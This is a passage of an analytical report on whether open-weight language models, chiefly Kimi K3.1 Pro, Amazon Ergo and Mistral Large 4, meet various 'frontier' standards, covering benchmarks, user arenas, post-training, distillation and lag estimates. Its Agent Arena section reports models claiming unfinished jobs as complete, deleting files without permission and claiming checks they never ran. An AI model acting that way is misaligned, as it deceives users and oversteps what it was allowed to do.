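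An assessment of an open-weight model should say which host ran it. If the model does well on the developer's service but badly on a cheaper one, the weights may be near the frontier even though the cheaper service isn't. A buyer with enough hardware can avoid a host's later changes by running its own copy, which isn't possible with a closed model.

### Agent Arena and user impressions

Agent Arena ranks models from real sessions in which people ask them to write code, research a subject or produce documents. Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so a model doesn't look better just because it got easier users. It compares each model with the average on signals such as user approval of the result, praise or complaints, and how well the model responds to correction.

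In early November, Arena ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its net improvement over the average was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for K3. On running command-line instructions without errors, it scored +7.9%, compared with −4.5% for K3. Arena lists some models more than once, at different effort settings, so fewer than twelve separate models may have been ahead of it. Arena also changed its method on 18 November, so later ranks may not be comparable.

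This is good evidence that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 in ordinary use, and that a fair number of entries were still better. It is weaker evidence about repeatability, because each user brings a different task. The +5.1% score is also relative to the other models in the arena and isn't a success rate.

Users notice problems that most benchmarks don't measure, such as a model ignoring corrections or producing work that is tiresome to review. *Computer Agent Arena*, a platform on which people compare agents that operate computers, finds that results on fixed benchmarks differ substantially from users' evaluations. Arena's sessions also reveal what it calls bluffing, in which a model presents a job as complete after leaving part of it undone. In October, Arena reported that even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never made. This finding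 came from its Alignment Index, which is based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models.

First impressions are much weaker evidence. Within hours of K3's release, developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading American model for designing web pages. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned at the time that viral demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability. K3 later came out barely above average in Agent Arena. The blind test wasn't necessarily wrong, since designing a web page and finishing a long job are different skills and newer rivals had arrived by then, but it covered only a small part of what people use models for.

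Demonstrations favour a new model because people share their successes. If 1,000 people try something that works 10% of the time, about 100 of them will have something impressive to post. Readers see something close to pass@1,000. A report is more useful if its author says how many attempts the result took and still holds the opinion after a few weeks.

Style can also sway people, so a confident, well-presented answer may win a vote even when it is wrong. In July, Arena added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference. K3.1 Pro's results may partly reflect this effect. It was 7.7% above average on praise and complaints but only 3.9% above on tasks that users explicitly confirmed as successful, where three other open-weight models beat it. Other biases can remain even when the models' names are hidden. In one kind of blind vote, people favoured the model on the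 left, and Arena had to correct for that.

Paid promotion is harder to correct for, because readers often can't tell who received money, free use or early access. Sponsored users have a reason to post only the best of many attempts. A buyer should give such posts no weight as evidence of consistency. Impressions from the buyer's own staff are worth collecting if the staff don't know which model they are using and record failures too.

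### A test plan for consistency

A buyer could take 100 tasks from its own work and run each one five times in its original wording and once in each of five rewordings, for a total of 1,000 runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 cost roughly $10 per task at maximum effort on the Intelligence Index, and at that rate the test would cost about $10,000. A small firm may have to use fewer tasks or a lower effort setting. The buyer should also run the leading closed model in the same way, because no absolute standard exists for how consistent a frontier model has to be.

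Five repeats are enough to find tasks on which a model's results vary, but not to show that it is reliable on any one task. A model that succeeds five times out of five could still have a true success rate of only 55%. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, it would need 299 successes in a row.

Running each task more than five times also does little to make the average more precise. If a model behaves as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, the average over 100 tasks with five runs each has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Twenty runs each reduce it only to 4.1. Using the 500 runs on 500 different tasks would cut it to 2.2 but would not measure repeatability. A buyer who has run each task five times and has money left should add tasks.

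Rewordings should sound like different colleagues asking for the same thing, and a person should check that the meaning hasn't changed. The useful comparison is the success rate on the rewordings divided by the rate on the original wording. A ratio of 0.8 means the model succeeds a fifth less often on the rewordings. Some runs should also include a tool that fails or a file in an unexpected format, since both happen in ordinary use.

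To show worst-case performance, the buyer should report the share of tasks on which the model succeeded in all ten runs, and the kinds of task on which it did worst. That share can be low even for a good model. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each run will succeed in all ten on only about 60% of tasks. This is another reason to compare the model with the leader under the same plan instead of setting a target in advance.

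How much consistency a buyer needs depends on whether someone checks the model's work. A model that fails one time in ten can be useful to a programmer who reads everything it writes, but may be unacceptable if it deals with customers without supervision.

Failures also differ in cost. Suppose one model fails on 50 jobs out of 1,000, each costing $10 to redo, and another fails on only 10 but deletes a database worth $50,000 in one of them. The second model succeeds more often but does about a hundred times as much damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, because it can cause harm along the way and still give a correct final answer. Reviewers should open the finished files, compare the model's claims with what it did, and grade each failure as minor, moderate or severe without knowing which model produced it.

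Severe failures need a separate limit because a good average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Even 1,000 runs without a severe failure would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and the actual upper bound is higher because the runs repeat the same 100 tasks. At a rate of 0.3%, a company that gives the model 10,000 jobs a month could still see 30 severe failures each month, so it should require a person's approval for any action it can't undo.

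## What post-training, architecture and size contribute

Facts about a model's training can explain a surprising score or suggest where to look for a weakness, but they shouldn't count towards the frontier label. If two models perform equally well and reliably on the same fresh tasks across the same range of subjects, a buyer has no reason to care that one has more parameters or that the other learned partly from a rival model's answers.

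Facts about training are useful to a regulator who may have to act before there is a model to test. They also matter to a government trying to predict a laboratory's next model, which will want to know whether the laboratory can make progress without copying. But an evaluator judging the quality of an existing model should treat these facts only as evidence, mainly about tasks that nobody has tested.

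### Mixture-of-experts models and total size

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step collects information from earlier tokens, and then a second step processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model splits the second step into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. During training, the router learns which experts reduce the model's errors on which tokens. The experts don't correspond to subjects such as law or physics.

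Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that the model's router picks 16 of 896 experts. The article, published before Moonshot AI disclosed the number of active parameters, estimated it at about 50 billion, which is 2.8 trillion × 16/896. That estimate would be right if all the parameters were in the experts. The actual figure implies that about 55 billion parameters, including those for attention, are used for every token, and that the chosen experts add about 49 billion.

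A host needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters, because any expert may be needed for the next token. But each token takes about a 27th of the arithmetic that an ordinary model of the same total size would require. For a buyer, total size is therefore mostly a guide to the hardware the model needs, and the number of active parameters is a better guide to its running cost.

Neither number is a good measure of capability by itself. By Artificial Analysis' count, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 while V4 Pro matched the older GPT-5. K3 and K3.1 Pro are the same size but scored 11 points apart on the Intelligence Index. Closed developers rarely publish sizes, but in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor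 that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, K3 needed nearly twice as many to compete with them.

Extra parameters help if everything else is equal, particularly by giving a model more room to store facts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters, only 23 billion of them active. On release it was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most tests of coding and of agentic work (long tasks done with tools). It lagged mainly on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. K3.1 Pro trails on the same two tests at more than seven times the size, so a shortage of parameters can't be the whole explanation. On AA-Omniscience, K2-Horizon was far better at avoiding made-up answers than the three closed models in the comparison, but it gave fewer correct ones. This would be expected if later training can teach a small model to say when it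 doesn't have an answer but can't add many facts.

### Attention over long inputs

Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it. A document of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons in each layer, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number.

Kimi K3 avoids most of this work in 69 of its 93 layers, which use a method that Moonshot AI calls Kimi Delta Attention. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the model reads, instead of looking back at every earlier token. In an earlier experimental model, this cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast at a million tokens. But a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long document. K3's other 24 layers still look back over the whole text.

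K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention in those 24 layers, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. For each new token, a small learned component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. At a million tokens, this is about 0.2% of the text. Skipped positions remain available, so the indexer can select them for the next token.

K3 also changes how information passes between layers. Most models add each layer's output to a running total, but K3's later layers can draw selectively on groups of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in Moonshot AI's experiments, a model with this design needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one. The company estimates that all its improvements to design, data and training methods together make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its previous model.

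Most of these designs reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, which can matter a great deal to a laboratory with limited computing. But the benefit should already show in the model's scores and price, so an evaluator who gave extra credit for the architecture would be counting it twice. Also, a model with a context window of a million tokens may not be able to use them all well.

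### The main steps of post-training

A pretrained model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers usually begin post-training by teaching the model to imitate good answers to many requests, written by people or other models.

Preference training comes next in many recipes. A person or a model compares two answers to the same request, and the developer fits a score r to answers so that

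probability that the judge prefers A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same logistic function as in item response theory. The developer then trains the model to write answers with high scores. This works for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as clarity. It can also teach the model to please the judge with a confident tone or a longer answer.

When a task's result can be checked, reinforcement learning rewards the model for that result instead of relying on a judge's preference. The developer builds task environments, each with a job, tools and a way to check the outcome. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then makes the steps in the two passing attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps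 in the six failed attempts less likely, in proportion to 0.25.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 57% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% chance will do so less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at making an occasional success dependable, but it has trouble when the model almost never succeeds. A developer can help by giving partial credit or easier tasks first.

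According to the third-party notes *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, Moonshot AI started K3's post-training with supervised examples, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions that differed in subject and reasoning effort. It then combined them into one model, which wrote its own answers with the specialists as teachers. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of domains together.

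### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, comparing the two comes close to a controlled experiment. Franzen gives Artificial Analysis' scores for both.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Odds of success rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% | 13.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% | 13.6 |
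| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialised knowledge) | 47% | 52% | 1.2 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% | 1.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% | 1.1 |

The large gains are on tests where the model has to act, look at the result and act again. Programming alone doesn't explain these gains, since scores on SciCode, which also tests programming, hardly changed. K3.1 Pro also improved a lot at office work, with its GDPval-AA rating rising by 312 points, enough to win about 86% of direct comparisons with K3.

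Long tasks magnify small improvements per step, just as they magnify small error rates. If a Terminal-Bench task had 50 equally hard, independent steps, for example, a score of 13% would require 96.0% success per step and a score of 67% would require 99.2%. A rise of about 3 percentage points per step would therefore produce the 54-point gain. The improvement would still be real, because errors per step would have fallen fivefold, whereas wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam fell by only about a tenth.

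These results suggest that post-training mostly improved K3's ability to carry out work it already partly knew how to do. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, post-training as letting the model access it, and the harness as letting the model apply it. Moonshot AI had already reported 88.3% for K3 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*), so the model must have known something about the command line.

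The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot AI also replaced the 24 attention layers. That change is unlikely to have caused the jump, since sparse attention mainly saves computing and the indexer can select every token in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. But adapting a model to new attention layers takes some training, and if the company used new general text for this, the small gain in knowledge may not come from post-training.

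A more serious problem is that new training tasks may resemble the tests. On Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, Moonshot AI's internal test of long programming tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 13.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although both tests involve long coding tasks. Perhaps training removed a specific difficulty K3 had with Terminal-Bench 4.0, such as the test's limits on computing resources, or perhaps the new training environments closely resembled that test. Either way, 54 points is probably too high an estimate of the general improvement.

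The cybersecurity results are evidence that much of the gain carries over to new tasks. Moonshot AI kept security material out of K3.1 Pro's training, but the model improved on the exploit-writing test about five-sixths as much as the version trained with that material, presumably from general coding practice. The test is the company's own, but the independent CyberGym result also supports this conclusion.

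A single pair of models also can't show what post-training could do elsewhere. Moonshot AI may have put much more effort into coding environments than into physics. If so, the flat CritPt score reflects its priorities and is weak evidence about the limits of post-training.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is an ordinary technique inside a laboratory, and the last stage of K3's post-training is an example. It becomes controversial when a developer uses it to copy a competitor's model without permission.

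Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve K3, The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article includes no reply from Moonshot AI. According to scaling01, Anthropic has said several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, but outsiders don't know how extensive the attempts were or how much they helped. Moonshot AI's documents don't establish whether it used Fable's outputs, and NVIDIA, which hosts K3, notes that the model card doesn't disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot AI collected them.

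A common claim is that distillation copies visible skills better than deep ones. The student trains on finished answers, usually without the failed attempts behind them, so it can learn what a good solution looks like without learning how to recover from its own mistakes. A lab distilling its own model can avoid this by letting the student make mistakes and having the teacher correct each token. That works best with the teacher's internal probabilities, which an outsider who pays for text normally can't get. An outsider can still ask the stronger model to grade the student's work, which scaling01 thinks may already count as distillation.

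Skills that the teacher model's owner blocks should be even harder to copy. The Decoder uses this to explain why K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench while the leading American models scored 76.2%. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain few examples of such attacks. The evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards turned off, so they measured abilities that a customer couldn't have copied.

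The explanation fits that result, but it fits K3's other results less well. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model about seven months older, on the mathematics test FrontierMath, and it scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests ordinary command-line work. The filters aren't meant to block either subject. A model trained too little on long, difficult tasks would have the same weaknesses even if it had never been trained on Claude's answers.

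K3.1 Pro is further evidence against a strong form of the claim. Its security scores rose sharply within about three months, and UK AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5. If copying had left a gap in K3, further training was enough to close much of it. Moonshot AI may have found a less guarded teacher model in the meantime, but its account of general coding practice is enough to explain the rise.

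The timing also limits what Fable could have contributed. It came out 37 days before K3, which left enough time to collect answers for the last stages of post-training, but probably not enough to influence the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot AI had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. If true, this somewhat weakens the case for distillation, because a company with more computing power than outsiders assumed would have had less need to copy.

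Chinese laboratories' rapid progress may have causes other than distillation. scaling01 points out that following a known direction is easier than finding it, that the popular benchmarks suit reinforcement learning, and that anyone who looks only at the fastest-improving laboratories will see rapid progress. scaling01 estimates that measured progress became faster in China than in the United States between August and October 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate, and any of the other causes could have produced the same change.

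A distilled model can be a frontier model if it passes the same tests as any other. scaling01 thinks Fable 5, which led the Intelligence Index in July, is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, so an evaluator who disqualified distilled models might have had to disqualify the leader. For a government assessing a laboratory, however, a good copy is weaker evidence that the laboratory could have reached the same level first. A buyer may have legal or ethical objections to unauthorised copying, which should affect the decision to buy but not the measurement of quality.

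### Does pretraining or reinforcement learning decide rank?

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the case for pretraining. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he thinks that the many other methods in AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. His measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

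Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on through N tokens. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37% for the right token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Apparently, small improvements in prediction can accompany very large differences in what a model can do.

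The same data also support the case for reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits nearly all of the company's progress in that time to post-training and the move to reasoning models. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) presents the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

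| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model but lacked o3's reasoning training, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Pre-training and post-training both helped, and post-training helped more in this comparison. The table has no model with both GPT-4.5's base and o3's reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the two gains would add up.

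Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to separate the two using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) came from something other than a better base model. That half includes the effects of reinforcement learning, distillation and any training aimed at benchmarks. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

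Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes the acceleration to OpenAI applying two years of research at once, after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. If gw is right, the acceleration reflects one company catching up and shouldn't be used to forecast progress across the whole industry.

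Capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most capability tests let a model reason at length, so a model could improve much more on loss than on those tests. Whatever the cause, a buyer can't assume that a sevenfold faster fall in loss means sevenfold faster progress on useful work.

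The evidence that reinforcement learning moved the frontier is mostly about timing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and suggests that each change marks when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived at that laboratory. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds faster progress around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that set-up, which suggests that gains from post-training can be narrower than a general index implies.

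Reinforcement learning seems to determine how models with similar bases rank, especially in work that a program can check. K3.1 Pro could hardly have risen so far without it. Its small gains in physics and specialised knowledge give some support to the stronger claim that pretraining provides a breadth which later training can't add. But o1 and o3 improved greatly at science and mathematics problems on an almost unchanged base, so post-training can improve more than coding. A fairer test would be for Moonshot AI to give K3 as much practice in research physics as it had in coding. If its CritPt score then stayed near 25%, the base would be the likely obstacle.

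### Using training facts in an evaluation

An evaluator who knows that K3.1 Pro shares K3's base should test specialised knowledge and mathematics early, because weaknesses in the base are the most likely to remain. Heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a reason to include work whose quality a person has to judge. Because the model uses sparse attention, the long-document tests should include both the usual search for a single fact and a few questions whose answers depend on more than 2,048 scattered positions, such as reconciling thousands of ledger entries.

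If the developer has released the base model's weights, an evaluator can also measure pretraining loss directly. The text has to be newer than the model's training data, as it was in Ivanov's study, and the result needs correcting for how each model divides text into tokens. If two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with a negative logarithm of 200, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second looks better, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some real progress.

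The losses that companies publish for their own models aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. An evaluator who gave points for good training would also have facts about open-weight models but only rumours about closed ones, because closed developers disclose so little about size and data.

When a model's score seems inconsistent with a fact about its training, the evaluator should run another test. For example, if a model with 23 billion active parameters scores close to the leading closed models, the evaluator should check for contamination. If the score holds up on new tasks, the evaluator should accept the score, however small the model is.

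## Do open-weight models meet the standard?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight models qualify as frontier models under the definitions that allow a year's delay. None of them matches the best closed models overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest and is about three months behind.

### The models available in December 2026

A model is open-weight only once its weights have been released, and this can decide which open model leads. Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face in late October and called it the strongest open model for agentic coding. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces the company's chart for Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Large 4 scored 41%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 40% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 31%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored about 66% on that test, but Moonshot had only promised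 to release its weights. It released them on 4 November, within the promised time and less than a week after Mistral made its claim, and K3.1 Pro became the higher-scoring open model on the test. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) confirms that anyone can now deploy the model independently.

K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are the leading Chinese models with downloadable weights. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is far smaller but surprisingly strong. In August, Willison (2026) noted that it scored 52 on the then-current Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are many times larger. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Alibaba announced a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, three days after Kimi K3. A preview isn't a release of weights, so an evaluator should leave Qwen3.8-Max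 out of the open-weight group until its files are available.

The newest major release is Ergo, an American model that Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) confirms that customers can download it and run it on their own hardware. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and quotes a warning that it may be hard to run elsewhere at first because Amazon optimised it for its own chips. By Amazon's figures, Ergo scores 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 5.1% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores zero, so Ergo is a large advance for American open-weight models.

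Mistral Large 4 is the best European model, with 1 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Its exact rank is unclear. Mistral reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Amazon measured 30.1%, below the 36.9% it measured for GLM-5.3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its data and training code. That model is more open than any above, but not necessarily more capable.

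### How to compute a lag

A model's lag is the time between the date the leading models reached a score and the date it matched them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June.

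A model's lag then grows by one day every day. By 3 December it was 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 for Ergo. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July and 194 days behind just before K3.1 Pro replaced it. If each new open-weight model is 60 days behind at release and the next one arrives 100 days later, someone who always uses the best one is between 60 and 160 days behind, and 110 on average.

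The lag also depends on which release date is used. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot AI's service from 23 October, when it was 52 days behind Fable 5.1. That figure is better for comparing Moonshot AI with its competitors, while 64 days is the right figure for someone who needs a copy of the weights.

These are all backward-looking lags, which scaling01 distinguishes from the forward-looking lag, the time the trailing side will take to reach today's best. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 on 3 December, so the forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model scores 368. This can only be forecast for now.

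### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* reports a Hugging Face estimate of two to five months.

| Source | What it compares | Scale | Period | Lag |
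|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro with closed models | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo with closed models | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight with best closed | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese with best American | ECI | 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with American models | ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
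| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with American models | Intelligence Index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight with closed | METR time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months |

The choice of tests alone can more than triple the estimated lag, as the two figures for Kimi K3 show. scaling01 calculates that agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was strong at both. The ECI gave more weight to subjects such as mathematics, where K3 was weak. Lags in single subjects can be even longer. Besides the one in cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

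Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends on its rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. A model can therefore count as having caught up when it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

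Epoch AI also reports the gap as 8 points on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Converting points to months requires a pace of progress:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

If the leading models gain 24 points a year, 8 points equals four months of progress; if they gain 15, it equals 6.4 months. Both paces are realistic, since scaling01 estimated 25 points a year for Anthropic and 14.3 for OpenAI. The best score in Epoch AI's data rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro the following April, or about 13 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would take over seven months, so the four-month figure is due more to the lenient matching rule than to fast progress.

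The seven-month average gap for Chinese models mostly reflects the past. It includes a 14-month gap in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and the data end around December 2025, before Kimi K3. The average also compares countries, so it includes closed Chinese models.

All these estimates use released models, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could make a large difference. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, and estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5. If Anthropic reached Fable 5's level on that date, Ergo was 282 days behind on 3 December instead of 177. scaling01 isn't certain that employees had the same version then, so the 282-day figure is only an illustration.

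Raschka's estimate of about three months is the best current figure for K3.1 Pro because it is the only overall estimate that includes the model. The lag may be longer in a particular subject.

### The verdict under each standard

| Standard | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than every model widely deployed for 12 months | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| At most a year behind the best | Yes, about 3 months | Yes, about 6 months | Probably, about 6 months |
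| Matches or exceeds the best released model | No | No | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (European presumption) | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| More than 10^26 FLOP (American state laws) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Breadth | No, but strong in office work and some coding | No | No |
| Consistency | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

K3.1 Pro passes the first two tests easily. Fable 5.1 had been on the market for less than a year and was better than the best models that had been out for longer, so K3.1 Pro, which is level with it, passes too. If its score does not change, K3.1 Pro will stay within the one-year limit until September 2027, and Ergo until June 2027. Both models fail the Seoul wording, "match or exceed", because Fable 5.2 is 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index and 45 ahead of Ergo.

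The estimate for Mistral Large 4 is rougher. In Amazon's table, it beats Claude Opus 4.8 on six tests and loses to it on the other six. Opus 4.8 came out in late May, which suggests that Mistral Large 4 is about six months behind. That estimate would have to be off by another six months to change the verdict.

Nobody outside the companies can say for certain whether open-weight models meet the compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with about 32 billion active parameters, which implies roughly 30 trillion training tokens. With the same number of tokens, K3's 104 billion active parameters would require about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but far below the American one of 10^26. At that level, K3.1 Pro would reach 10^26 only if post-training used more than four times as much compute as pretraining.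 However, Moonshot AI might have used many more tokens, and it hasn't published a total.

Raschka's model gallery lists Ergo as having 55 billion active parameters. Ergo and Mistral Large 4 would each cross the European threshold if trained on slightly more than 30 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount, so either model could be above or below the threshold.

Newer evidence has weakened the case that K3.1 Pro performs well across a broad range of subjects. In October, it looked close to the leaders in most subjects except science. Amazon's December table includes 11 tests scored in percentages or on a similar scale, and K3.1 Pro is within 10 points of the best score on four of them and more than 20 points behind on the other seven. Ergo is within 10 points on three tests and more than 20 behind on five. Claude Opus 5.5 is within 10 points on ten tests and never more than 20 behind.

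Seven of the 11 tests are about software, and Amazon wrote three of those, so the count exaggerates the number of separate weaknesses. But some large gaps appear on tests Amazon didn't write. On ProgramBench, which scaling01 considers informative because of its scope and long tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 24.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 68.8%. Moonshot AI's own table, reproduced by 问舟, uses a different score for that test but also shows K3.1 Pro far behind, with 31.5 to Opus 5.5's 65.0. K3.1 Pro therefore seems near the frontier in office work and ordinary coding tasks, but not in science or large software projects.

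No published study has measured whether any of these three models gives the same result when it repeats a task. K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place in Agent Arena suggests users found it good but not among the very best, and Ergo is only days old. "Not shown" in the table means that buyers have to test the models' consistency themselves, not that the models are unreliable.

### The argument that open-weight models are frontier models

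People who think open-weight models have reached the frontier argue that these models are only a short time behind closed models, that they score higher on some tests, and that people use both for the same work.

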